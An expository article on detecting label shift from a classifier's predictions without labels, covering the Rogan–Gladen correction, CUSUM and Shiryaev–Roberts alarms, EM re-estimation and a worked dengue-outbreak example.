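# Detecting label shift without labels, and how a classifier's error rates limit the detection

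## What label shift is and how much of it a classifier's predictions show

Label shift is a change in how common each class is among the cases that reach a classifier, while the cases within each class look the same as before. For example, a clinic might use software to predict from a few measurements whether a feverish child has dengue. When an outbreak begins, a growing share of the children have the disease. The clinic has no laboratory tests to confirm the predictions, so its only evidence of the increase is in the predictions themselves.

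Evans and G'Sell (2024), in *Sequential label shift detection in classification data*, study this case and give two reasons for an early alarm. Health authorities have to respond to the outbreak, and the classifier needs adjusting because its predictions are based on how common dengue used to be. How soon a monitor can raise that alarm from predictions alone depends heavily on how often the classifier makes each kind of error. The mathematics comes from two older fields, the statistics of imperfect diagnostic tests and the theory of sequential alarms, which began in factory quality control.

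### The assumption

Write X for the inputs of a case (the child's temperature, blood counts and so on) and Y for its true class, 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The class share p is the fraction of cases that are truly positive, p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. Label shift means that p₁ differs from p₀ while the distribution of X given Y stays the same for both values of Y. The distribution of all inputs is then a mixture of two fixed ingredients,

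f(x) = p · f(x | Y = 1) + (1 − p) · f(x | Y = 0),

and only the proportion p can move. It follows that any change in the inputs must come from a change in the class share, a point that *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes in justifying a test of this kind.

The more familiar assumption, covariate shift, is that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the inputs stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use pneumonia to show how this assumption can go wrong. Under covariate shift, a patient with a cough would be as likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic as in a quiet month.

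Lipton and his co-authors favour the label shift assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common but usually doesn't change its symptoms. A strain with different symptoms would break the assumption.

### Scores, hard labels and error rates

Many two-class classifiers compute a score and then compare it with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer, called the hard label. Here, the score is an estimated probability that the case is positive. *Sensitivity and Specificity of a Novel Classifier for the Early Diagnosis of Dengue* (Tuan, Nhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a classifier that computes a child's risk of dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count, and labels the child positive if the risk is at least 33.3%. The researchers chose that threshold because they considered a missed dengue case twice as bad as a false positive.

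Two numbers describe the errors of the hard labels. Sensitivity (Se) is the fraction of true positives that the classifier calls positive, and specificity (Sp) is the fraction of true negatives that it calls negative. Their sum minus one is Youden's J:

J = Se + Sp − 1.

A perfect classifier has J = 1. A coin toss has J = 0, and so does a classifier that calls everything positive.

Label shift does not change a classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Lipton and colleagues prove this from the fact that a prediction depends on the true class only through the inputs. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions within each class. Evans and G'Sell (2021) point out in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* that the same holds for the whole distribution of scores within each class. Error rates that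 a clinic measured on confirmed cases last year therefore still apply during the outbreak, and everything below relies on this.

Label shift does change what an individual score means. A score of 0.4 estimates the chance of dengue at the old class share. Once dengue is more common, a child with the same blood counts has a higher chance than 0.4, but the classifier still outputs 0.4 until someone adjusts it.

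### From the true share to the predicted one

Let q be the predicted-positive rate, the fraction of all cases that the classifier calls positive. This is the quantity a monitor can count. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the law of total probability. Positive calls come from two groups. True positives make up a fraction p of the cases, and the classifier calls a fraction Se of them positive. True negatives make up the remaining 1 − p, and the classifier wrongly calls a fraction 1 − Sp of them positive. Adding the two,

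q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + J · p.

This is a straight line in p with slope J. Writing it once for the period before the change and once for the period after, and subtracting, removes the constant:

q₁ − q₀ = J (p₁ − p₀).

When the true share of positives changes, the predicted-positive rate changes by J times as much. As the true share goes from 0 to 1, the predicted-positive rate goes only from 1 − Sp to Se, an interval of length J.

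At J = 0 the line is flat, because the classifier is as likely to label a negative case positive as it is a positive case. Edwards and colleagues note that the predicted rate then carries no information about the true share, however many cases one collects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one language model marks another's answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that accepts every answer has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so the measured accuracy is 100% whatever the true accuracy is. A negative J is less of a problem because one can reverse the classifier's outputs, as Forman (2005) observes in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*.

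So when J is not zero, the class share has changed if and only if the predicted-positive rate has. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, under two conditions. The table of how often each class receives each prediction must be invertible, and every class that appears after the change must have been present before it. For two classes, both present beforehand, the table is invertible exactly when J ≠ 0.

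### Why the predicted share is usually wrong

An imperfect classifier shrinks the change, and it also misstates the level. The predicted-positive rate equals the true share only where false positives and false negatives cancel, that is, where (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Se)p. Solving for p gives a single point:

p* = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)).

When the true share p differs from p*, the error in the predicted share q is proportional to the distance between p and p*, because q − p* = J (p − p*). If J is between 0 and 1, q lies between p and p*, so the predicted share is too high when p is below p* and too low when p is above it.

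dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, show the cancellation with a toy classifier that is right 77% of the time. It meets 1,000 positives and 500 negatives, misses 170 of the positives, wrongly accepts 170 of the negatives, and so reports exactly 1,000 positives. The match is an accident of the mix. Given 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same error rates would produce about 755 positive calls.

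Even a better-trained classifier counts correctly at only one class share, p*. Forman trained one on 100 positive and 100 negative documents, and it reached an F-measure (a combined score for finding the positives without including too many negatives) of nearly 90%. Its counts were still consistently off whenever the test documents weren't evenly split between the classes. Forman also points out that moving the threshold until the two kinds of error balance doesn't solve the problem, because the balance depends on the unknown class share. Adding up the scores instead of counting the hard labels also fails, because the scores were calibrated to the old class mix.

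How much this matters depends on how far the true share is from p*. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so p* = 0.75. The judge therefore overestimates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for any model above 75%. Even a good test can give a misleading share of positives when positives are rare. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa that Edwards and colleagues reanalyse, 12 of 225 tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected share is 2.4%. That correction is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected women.

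Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier that calls about 0.1% of patients positive in the autumn, when 0.1% have pneumonia, and 5% in January. They suspect that the true January rate is higher than 5%, and the formula confirms it. The predicted and true rates match in autumn, so p* is about 0.1%. The predicted rate in January is far above p*, so the true rate must be higher still. With J = 0.7, for instance, it would be about 7.1%.

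### The running example

The running example is the dengue clinic of Evans and G'Sell. They fitted their own classifier to patients recruited by Tuan and colleagues, and at a threshold of 0.33 it has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.82. About 30% of the children at the clinic have dengue at first. In the simulated outbreak, dengue becomes five times as common in the population, so for every 70 children with some other fever, the clinic receives about 150 with dengue instead of 30. The share of children with dengue therefore rises from p₀ = 0.30 to p₁ = 0.68.

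Here J = 0.70 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.52. The predicted-positive rates are

q₀ = 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.336,

q₁ = 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.534.

A rise of 38 percentage points in the true share appears as a rise of just under 20 points in the predictions. The fixed point, p* = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.30) = 0.375, lies between the two true shares, so the classifier slightly overstates dengue before the outbreak and badly understates it afterwards. Someone who took the counts at face value would think dengue had risen from a third of the children to about half, when it had risen from under a third to more than two thirds.

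The threshold of 0.33 maximises sensitivity plus specificity, and therefore J and the visible change. J does not determine the level of the predicted-positive rate, though. Tuan and colleagues' original classifier has a sensitivity of 74.8% and a specificity of 76.3%, which give nearly the same J (0.51) but a p* of about 0.48. In the same outbreak, its predicted-positive rate would rise from 0.39 to 0.58, almost the same increase from a different starting point.

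### How much one case tells a monitor

A clinic receives patients one at a time, so a monitor weighs each new observation by its likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. A confirmed dengue case has a ratio of 0.68/0.30 = 2.27, which is evidence for an outbreak, and a confirmed negative has a ratio of 0.32/0.70 = 0.46, which is evidence against one. For independent cases, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

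The log likelihood ratio is useful for detecting a change because it is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, in the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). With confirmed diagnoses in the running example, the averages are −0.302 and +0.306, so a running total of the ratio tends to fall before the outbreak and rise once it starts. The average after the change is the information per case. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

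A monitor that has only hard labels can do the same sum, using the predicted-positive rates in place of the class shares.

| | True labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rate before the change | 0.300 | 0.336 |
| Positive rate after the change | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Information per case, in nats | 0.306 | 0.082 |

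The hard labels retain about 52% of the visible change but only 27% of the information, because information grows roughly with the square of the change in a rate (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

Two averages measure how well an alarm works. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of cases before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and longer is better. The detection delay is the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, and shorter is better. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2 on the accumulated evidence, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would respond faster, but on the same data it raises a false alarm at observation 112. Researchers therefore compare delays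 only between monitors set to the same mean time to false alarm.

The information per case limits how quickly a shift can be detected. When false alarms have to be very rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is approximately the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, divided by the information per case, so halving the information roughly doubles the delay.

### Two oracles and four levels of knowledge

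Measuring how much delay a classifier adds requires an ideal monitor for comparison, and there are two candidates. The label oracle receives the true class of every case. The input oracle receives no labels but uses the exact distribution of the inputs before and after the change. Evans and G'Sell call both "optimal CUSUM" (CUSUM is a standard alarm built on the running total just described). In their simulations the name refers to the input oracle, and in their dengue study it refers to the label oracle, which uses the confirmed diagnoses.

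The difference is large when the classes overlap. If a child's blood counts fit dengue and an ordinary fever about equally well, the label oracle, which is given the true class, records a ratio of either 2.27 or 0.46. The input oracle can only record a value in between, and better software would not change that, because the inputs themselves are ambiguous. In their 2021 paper, Evans and G'Sell show that the two oracles coincide when the classes are separable, meaning that the inputs always determine the class. With any overlap, the label oracle has strictly more information per case. Seeing the inputs as well would add nothing, since label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged.

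Below the two oracles come the monitors that a clinic could actually run, which makes four levels of knowledge:

1. True labels. The monitor receives every confirmed diagnosis, and its information per case depends only on p₀ and p₁.
2. Exact input distributions. The monitor loses whatever the overlap between the classes hides.
3. Estimated scores. The monitor has the output of a classifier trained on a finite set of labelled cases, and loses more to the extent that the scores differ from the true probabilities.
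4. Hard labels. The monitor has only the yes-or-no answers, so a child just above the threshold counts the same as a child with an unmistakable case.

The available information can only fall from one level to the next. In the running example, the label oracle has 0.306 nats per case and the hard labels have 0.082, so the input oracle must lie between them. For actual alarms, however, the order at the bottom of the list can reverse. Badly calibrated scores give each case the wrong weight, and a monitor that uses them could do worse than one that counts hard labels and uses their known error rates.

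## 1954 to 1999: sequential alarms when the true labels are visible

The label oracle's problem arose in factories long before anyone trained a classifier. An inspector marks each item as good or defective and wants to know quickly when the share of defective items rises. Statisticians developed alarms for this purpose, and a clinic with a confirmed diagnosis for every child could use them too.

Repeating an ordinary significance test at a fixed error rate eventually produces a false alarm if the testing never stops. In the running example, suppose the clinic groups its confirmed diagnoses into batches of 20 and raises an alarm whenever a batch contains 10 or more cases of dengue. While the true share of dengue is 30%, a batch reaches 10 by chance only 4.8% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard for a single test. Over 50 batches, however, the clinic has a 91% chance of at least one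 false alarm, and the first comes after about 21 batches on average, or 417 diagnoses.

Testing the latest 20 cases after every new patient would give 20 times as many chances of a false alarm. Successive tests would also share 19 of their 20 cases, so their results would be strongly correlated. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give this correlation as a main reason why the mathematics of a single test doesn't apply to a stream. Bigger batches make each test more reliable but take longer to fill. If an outbreak starts at the beginning of a batch of 20, the alarm comes after about 21 cases on average.

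Walter Shewhart's control charts, which date from the 1920s, have a similar weakness. Each point depends only on the latest measurement or sample, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that ignoring earlier data can delay detection unacceptably when the change is small.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM, a chart that accumulates evidence from case to case. The evidence that the change happened just before case k is the product of the likelihood ratios of all the cases from k onwards. Since k is unknown, the CUSUM uses the k that gives the largest product.

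Finding that maximum doesn't require a search through the past. Every candidate product gains the same new factor when a case arrives, so the clinic can keep just the largest one, R, and update it by

R ← max(1, R) · λ,

where λ is the likelihood ratio of the new case. If R has fallen below 1, the recent cases are evidence against a change, and the best starting point is now the new case itself. The update therefore replaces R by 1 before multiplying. The alarm sounds when R reaches a threshold. On the log scale, the same chart adds log λ for each case and resets to 0 whenever the sum would go negative.

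The table shows ten confirmed diagnoses, with the outbreak starting at case 5. A positive diagnosis multiplies the evidence by 2.27 and a negative one by 0.46. The last two columns are for the two rules described after this one.

| Case | True label | CUSUM | Shiryaev's probability of a change | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 0.46 | 0.5% | 0.46 |
| 2 | positive | 2.27 | 3.2% | 3.30 |
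| 3 | negative | 1.04 | 2.0% | 1.97 |
| 4 | negative | 0.47 | 1.4% | 1.36 |
| 5 | positive | 2.27 | 5.2% | 5.34 |
| 6 | positive | 5.14 | 12.9% | 14.37 |
| 7 | negative | 2.35 | 6.8% | 7.03 |
| 8 | positive | 5.32 | 16.0% | 18.20 |
| 9 | positive | 12.07 | 31.4% | 43.51 |
| 10 | positive | 27.35 | 51.7% | 100.89 |

The CUSUM is 0.47 after case 4, so it restarts from 1 at case 5. The final value of 27.35 is the product of only the last six ratios. With the threshold of 157 calculated below, the alarm would come at case 13 if the next three children also had dengue.

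Without the reset, the product of all ten ratios would be only 5.9. The difference is much larger after a long quiet period, because the log of the product falls about as fast before the outbreak as it rises during it. After 1,000 quiet cases, it would take nearly 1,000 outbreak cases to bring the product back to its starting value.

### Shiryaev's Bayesian rule

In work published in 1963, Albert Shiryaev treated the change time as random. If the change hasn't happened yet, it happens at the next case with a fixed probability ρ, so the change time has a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/ρ cases. The monitor computes the probability that the change has occurred, given all the labels so far, and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough.

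The calculation is easiest in terms of the odds O, the probability that the change has occurred divided by the probability that it hasn't. Each case changes the odds in two steps. The first allows for the possibility that the change has only just happened, which raises the odds from O to (O + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The second multiplies by the likelihood ratio of the new label. Together,

O ← (O + ρ)/(1 − ρ) · λ, starting from O = 0.

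The table uses ρ = 0.01, or one outbreak per 100 cases on average. By case 10 the odds are 1.07, a probability of about 52%.

If the clinic acts only when the probability of a change is at least 95%, then at most 5% of its alarms are false, provided the model is right. The prior also contributes some evidence, because a change becomes more likely as time passes. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay for a small false-alarm probability α as roughly log(1/α) divided by the sum of the information per case and |log(1 − ρ)|. With ρ = 0.01, the second term is 0.01, compared with 0.306 from each label, so nearly all the evidence in the running example comes from the labels.

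### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

A clinic may have no sensible value for ρ. Dividing Shiryaev's odds by ρ gives a quantity R = O/ρ with the update R ← (1 + R)/(1 − ρ) · λ. As ρ shrinks to zero, this becomes

R ← (1 + R) · λ, starting from R = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, also named after S. W. Roberts, who published it in 1966. It adds up the products of likelihood ratios, while the CUSUM takes the largest of them. In the table, its value is never below the CUSUM's, and by case 10 it is almost four times as high because several nearby starting points fit the data quite well.

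Its threshold is easy to choose. Before the change, λ averages exactly 1 (in the example, 0.30 × 2.27 + 0.70 × 0.46 ≈ 1), so R grows by 1 per case on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this to show that the average R at a false alarm equals the average time to that alarm. The alarm sounds only when R reaches or passes the threshold, so a threshold of 500 guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 500 cases.

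### What each rule is optimal for

If the change time follows the geometric prior, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of all rules with the same probability of a false alarm. Without a prior, no single rule has the shortest delay for every change time, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains. Researchers therefore compare rules by their worst-case delay, and the best rule depends on how they define the worst case.

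Lorden's 1971 definition is the stricter one. It takes the average delay for the least favourable change time and the least favourable sequence of labels before the change. For the CUSUM, the worst case is an outbreak that begins when the chart is at its floor, with no evidence built up. Lorden proved that the CUSUM is optimal by this measure in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at any mean time to false alarm that the threshold can be set to give.

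Moshe Pollak argued in 1985 for a milder criterion, which still assumes the least favourable change time but averages over the earlier labels. By this measure, the delay of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure stays within a constant of the best possible as false alarms become rare. For Pollak's modified version, which starts from a random value instead of zero, the gap shrinks to zero. If the clinic restarts the ordinary version after each false alarm and the outbreak comes in the distant future, no other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter average delay.

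The choice of procedure matters most for small changes. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, reports that each procedure is noticeably better by its own criterion when the mean of a normal variable moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The advantages shrink when the mean moves by one standard deviation. The outbreak in the running example moves the average label by about 0.8 standard deviations, so either procedure should work. The calculations below use the CUSUM.

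### Lorden's law

The limit on detection delay given earlier also comes from Lorden's 1971 work:

detection delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / information per case.

Lorden showed that a CUSUM with a threshold of 500 has a mean time to false alarm of at least 500 cases, and *Beyond boundaries* outlines the proof. It begins with a test that multiplies likelihood ratios from one fixed case onwards and stops if the product ever reaches 500. When nothing has changed, the chance that this test ever stops is at most 1 in 500. The CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test of this kind at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of them stops.

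The delay follows from the test that starts at the moment of the change. The log of its product must reach log 500 and rises on average by the information per case, so the test needs about log 500 divided by that information, in cases. The alarm can come earlier if another test stops first, but it can't come after this test stops. Lorden also proved the harder result that no other rule can improve on this ratio in the limit of rare false alarms.

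Because of the logarithm, extra protection against false alarms adds fairly little delay. Each tenfold increase in the mean time to false alarm adds about the same number of cases to the delay, which is log 10 / 0.306, or 7.5, for confirmed dengue diagnoses.

### The Bernoulli CUSUM

For yes-or-no labels, the log likelihood ratio takes only two values, and the chart reduces to a count. In 1999 Reynolds and Stoumbos analysed this version, the Bernoulli CUSUM, for a factory that inspects every item. On the log scale, a positive adds log(p₁/p₀) and a negative adds log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a negative number when p₁ is greater than p₀. Dividing everything by the difference between these two steps gives

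C ← max(0, C + x − k),

where x is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and

k = log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))).

In the running example, k = 0.489. A child with dengue raises the count by 0.511, and a child without it lowers the count by 0.489. The count tends to climb whenever the share of positives is above 48.9%, so this chart would also detect outbreaks somewhat smaller than the one it was designed for, though more slowly. The clinic seldom knows p₁ beforehand. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, treat p₁ as a tuning parameter. Setting it close to p₀ makes the chart more sensitive to small increases. Another approach averages over many possible values of p₁.

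Reynolds and Stoumbos found that the Bernoulli CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart on grouped items. It is also faster than a CUSUM of group totals, because that chart can't use a total until the group is complete.

They also found a way to calculate the chart's performance exactly. A small adjustment to p₁ can make k a simple fraction, so that the count can take only a limited number of values. In the running example, designing the chart for p₁ = 0.70 instead of 0.68 makes k exactly one half. Each positive then moves the chart up one level and each negative moves it down one, with a floor at zero. Let T_j be the average number of cases it takes to get from level j to level j + 1 when a fraction p of the cases are positive. At the floor T₀ = 1/p, and above it

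T_j = (1 + (1 − p) · T_{j−1}) / p,

because one case is always needed, and a negative means that the chart has to regain the level below as well. Adding up these times gives the average wait for an alarm. With p = 0.30 the sum is the mean time to false alarm, and with p = 0.68 it is the delay:

| Alarm level | Mean time to false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 286 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 687 | 14.2 |

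No alarm level gives a false-alarm time of exactly 500. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) has the same problem in its simulations and uses the smallest achievable value above 500.

These delays assume that the chart is at its floor when the outbreak starts. In practice the chart has usually been running for a while and may already be a level or two up, which shortens the average delay in this example by a little over one case. Mousavi and Reynolds consider this running-chart average the most reasonable single measure of performance. The worst-case delay, measured from the floor, is easier to calculate and is the one Lorden's law describes.

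All of this also assumes that the labels are independent, which may not hold for an infectious disease if relatives fall ill together. Mousavi and Reynolds examined a chart for detecting a rise in defective items from 1% to 2.5%. When the items were independent, the mean time to a false alarm was about 29,200 items. A correlation of 0.1 between successive items reduced it to about 12,700, with the defect rate still at 1%.

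### The label oracle's delay

For a CUSUM with any threshold h on the log scale, two simple formulas approximate both averages. A run of the chart is a series of cycles that start at 0. Each cycle ends when the statistic either reaches h and raises an alarm or returns to 0. The average time to an alarm is therefore the average length of a cycle divided by the probability that a cycle ends in an alarm.

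To calculate these, we assume that an attempt starts at 0 and fails once the sum drops by a tiny amount ε, and we ignore any overshoot past either boundary. D(before‖after) is the average amount by which the log likelihood ratio falls per case before the change. Calculating the false-alarm time then takes three steps.

1. Since λ averages 1 before the change, the exponential of the sum must have the same average at the end of an attempt as at the start. This makes the chance of success about ε/(e^h − 1).
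2. By a result called Wald's identity, the average sum at the end of an attempt equals the average step times the average number of steps. The average final sum is about hε/(e^h − 1) − ε, and dividing it by the average step, −D(before‖after), gives the length of an attempt.
3. Dividing that length by the chance of success cancels ε.

The result is

mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D(before‖after).

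After the change, 1/λ averages 1 instead, and the chance of success becomes ε/(1 − e^−h). The same steps then give

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / D(after‖before),

where D(after‖before) is the information per case.

When the true labels move from 0.30 to 0.68, D(before‖after) is 0.302 and the information per case is 0.306. A mean time to false alarm of 500 requires h = 5.06, equivalent to a threshold of 157 for R. The delay is then (5.06 − 1 + 0.006)/0.306, or about 13.3 cases.

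False-alarm times vary widely around their mean. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that they are roughly exponentially distributed when the threshold is high. With a mean of 500 cases, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 is therefore about 18%.

The formulas are less reliable for choosing a threshold than for comparing delays, because they ignore overshoot. The last label before an alarm usually pushes the sum past h, so the chart behaves as if its threshold were a bit higher. In Noonan's example, where a normal mean rises by one standard deviation, simulation gives a false-alarm time of 500 at h = 4.39, but the simple formula would require h = 5.55. The error mostly cancels when comparing delays at the same false-alarm time, because overshoot lengthens both the average false-alarm time and the average delay, as a higher threshold would.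 For the two exact charts above, with false-alarm times of 286 and 687, the formulas predict delays of 11.5 and 14.3, which are almost exactly right.

Lorden's law on its own gives a longer delay, log 500 / 0.306 = 20.3 cases. The difference of seven cases has two causes of similar size:

- **The threshold.** The law uses log 500 = 6.21, which is sure to give a false-alarm time of at least 500. But before the outbreak the chart keeps falling back to its floor, so the actual time would be over 1,600. Lowering the threshold to 5.06 brings it down to 500 and saves 3.8 cases.
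- **The resets.** The law counts the whole climb from 0 to the threshold. Early in the outbreak, a few negatives may push the sum down, but the floor cancels any fall below zero. This is the −1 in the delay formula, and it saves another 3.3 cases.

Both reductions in delay stay nearly constant as the mean time to false alarm grows, so they become a smaller share of the total delay. When false alarms average a million cases apart, the law gives a delay of 45 cases and the fuller formula gives 38.

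## 1978 to 2019: testing batches of predictions for a changed class mix

The delays just calculated assume a confirmed diagnosis for every child. Epidemiologists often don't have confirmed diagnoses, so they survey a population with an imperfect test and estimate the share of people who have the disease from the positive results, correcting for the test's errors. This correction treats the results as a single batch, as do the tests for label shift that machine-learning researchers developed later.

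### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The predicted-positive rate is q = (1 − Sp) + J · p. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, and epidemiologists now call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift*, dates solutions to the same problem back to at least 1966. In the running example, the classifier calls 53.4% of children positive during the outbreak, and the formula gives (0.534 − 0.18)/0.52 = 0.68, which is the true share.

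With a finite number of cases n, the observed rate varies around q with variance q(1 − q)/n. Adding the constant Sp − 1 doesn't change the variance, but dividing by J divides it by J²:

variance of the corrected share = q(1 − q) / (n J²).

Before the outbreak this variance is 0.825/n, compared with 0.21/n for a clinic that counts confirmed diagnoses. The clinic that uses the classifier's hard labels therefore needs 3.9 times as many children for the same precision. Most of this increase comes from the factor 1/J², which is 3.7 here and would be 100 for a classifier with J = 0.1.

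The extra variance comes from the classifier's mistakes, as one can see by splitting the numerator:

q(1 − q) = J² p(1 − p) + p · Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p) · Sp(1 − Sp).

The first term is the ordinary variation in how many children have dengue. The other two are the variation in how many positives the classifier misses and how many negatives it wrongly accepts. Dividing by J² restores the first term to p(1 − p) and enlarges the other two. In the example, the classifier's mistakes account for about three quarters of the total.

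This assumes that the clinic knows Se and Sp exactly. If it estimated them from m confirmed positives and r confirmed negatives, Edwards and colleagues give two more terms from the 1978 paper:

Se(1 − Se) p² / (m J²) + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)² / (r J²).

Testing more new patients doesn't reduce either term. With 100 confirmed cases of each kind, the standard error in the running example can't fall below 5.8 percentage points, however many children the classifier screens. In the East African HIV survey, the specificity term makes up about four fifths of the variance.

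The estimate can also be impossible. If the dengue classifier calls only 12 of 100 children positive, the formula gives a share of −12%, because a specificity of 0.82 implies at least 18% positive calls on average. Edwards and colleagues note that the error rates may not apply to the people in the survey when this happens. In a small sample, the result may also be due to chance.

Researchers now use the same correction when a language model grades other models' answers, as Lee and colleagues recommend. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the estimated J is small. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, measures the average difference between predicted and true labels on a small labelled set and subtracts it from the predicted share. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and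 colleagues proved that this method has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples.

That advantage depends on having labels for a random sample of the current cases, and the dengue clinic has no such labels. Its labelled cases come from before the outbreak, when the predicted share was 3.6 points too high. Subtracting 3.6 points from the current predicted share of 53.4% gives 49.8%, but the true share is 68%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works because label shift leaves Se and Sp unchanged.

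However, the clinic doesn't need the correction to detect a change. Dividing by J enlarges the apparent change and its standard error by the same factor, so the evidence for a change is the same before and after correcting. The clinic can measure q₀ by running the classifier on old cases and then check whether the new rate differs from it. Errors in Se and Sp affect the clinic's estimate of the outbreak's size, but they don't cause false alarms in this test.

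### Re-estimating the share from scores

Counting hard labels ignores how confident the classifier was. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* how to estimate a new class share from the classifier's scores instead. Their method applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data are missing, in this case the true labels.

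Let s be a case's score, which assumes the old share p₀. The loop has three steps:

1. Start with the old share as the current estimate, p = p₀.
2. Adjust every score to the current estimate using Bayes' rule:

   s′ = (p/p₀) s / [(p/p₀) s + ((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))(1 − s)].

3. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the new estimate of p, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

For a child with a score of 0.4, the adjusted chance of dengue is 0.77 once the share has risen from 0.30 to 0.68.

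The hard labels from the running example illustrate the loop. Before the outbreak, 62.5% of the children called positive and 13.6% of those called negative have dengue, so every child gets a score of 0.625 or 0.136. During the outbreak, 53.4% of the children get the higher score. The first pass averages the unadjusted scores and gives 0.40, which is much too low. The next three passes give 0.47, 0.53 and 0.57, and the loop settles at 0.68.

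This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With two classes and hard labels, EM gives the same result whenever that estimate lies between 0 and 1. When the estimate falls outside that range, EM's result still stays within it. EM's main advantage comes from using scores that are finer than hard labels.

Saerens and colleagues also derived a test for whether the share has changed at all. The denominator in step 2 is the likelihood ratio of the case's inputs, comparing the new share with the old one:

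λ = (p/p₀) s + ((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))(1 − s).

The test statistic is twice the sum of log λ over the batch, calculated with the final estimate of p. If nothing has changed and the batch is large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. For two classes, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

After a change, each additional case raises the statistic by about twice the information per case. In the running example, the increase is 0.61 for true labels and 0.16 for hard labels. The information per case therefore determines how large a batch has to be, just as it limits the delay of a sequential alarm.

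Their main experiment used artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to batches of 1,000 cases in which the positive share ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated this ten times. At the 1% significance level, the test detected the change in all ten runs for every share other than 50%, and it never signalled a change at 50%, the share in the training data.

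These were easy cases because the smallest change was 10 percentage points, more than six times the standard error of an estimate from true labels. Ten runs are also too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The estimates themselves were less accurate. When the true share was 10%, EM gave 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method, which extends Rogan–Gladen to any number of classes, gave 18.1%. Part of the confusion-matrix method's error may come from measuring the classifier's error rates on the training data, where a classifier usually makes fewer errors than on new data. This inflates J, which makes the correction too small. EM was also closer on two of three medical data sets with a true share of 20%. For diabetes, EM gave 24.8% and the confusion-matrix method gave 31.3%. For liver disorders, the confusion-matrix method was closer, at 21.5% against 24.6%.

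### Why the scores need calibrating

EM treats the scores as correct probabilities. If they aren't, it can detect a shift that never happened. Suppose the dengue scores average 0.35 on ordinary days, although only 30% of the children have dengue. Starting from p₀ = 0.30, the first pass moves the estimate to 0.35, and with enough data the test will raise a false alarm.

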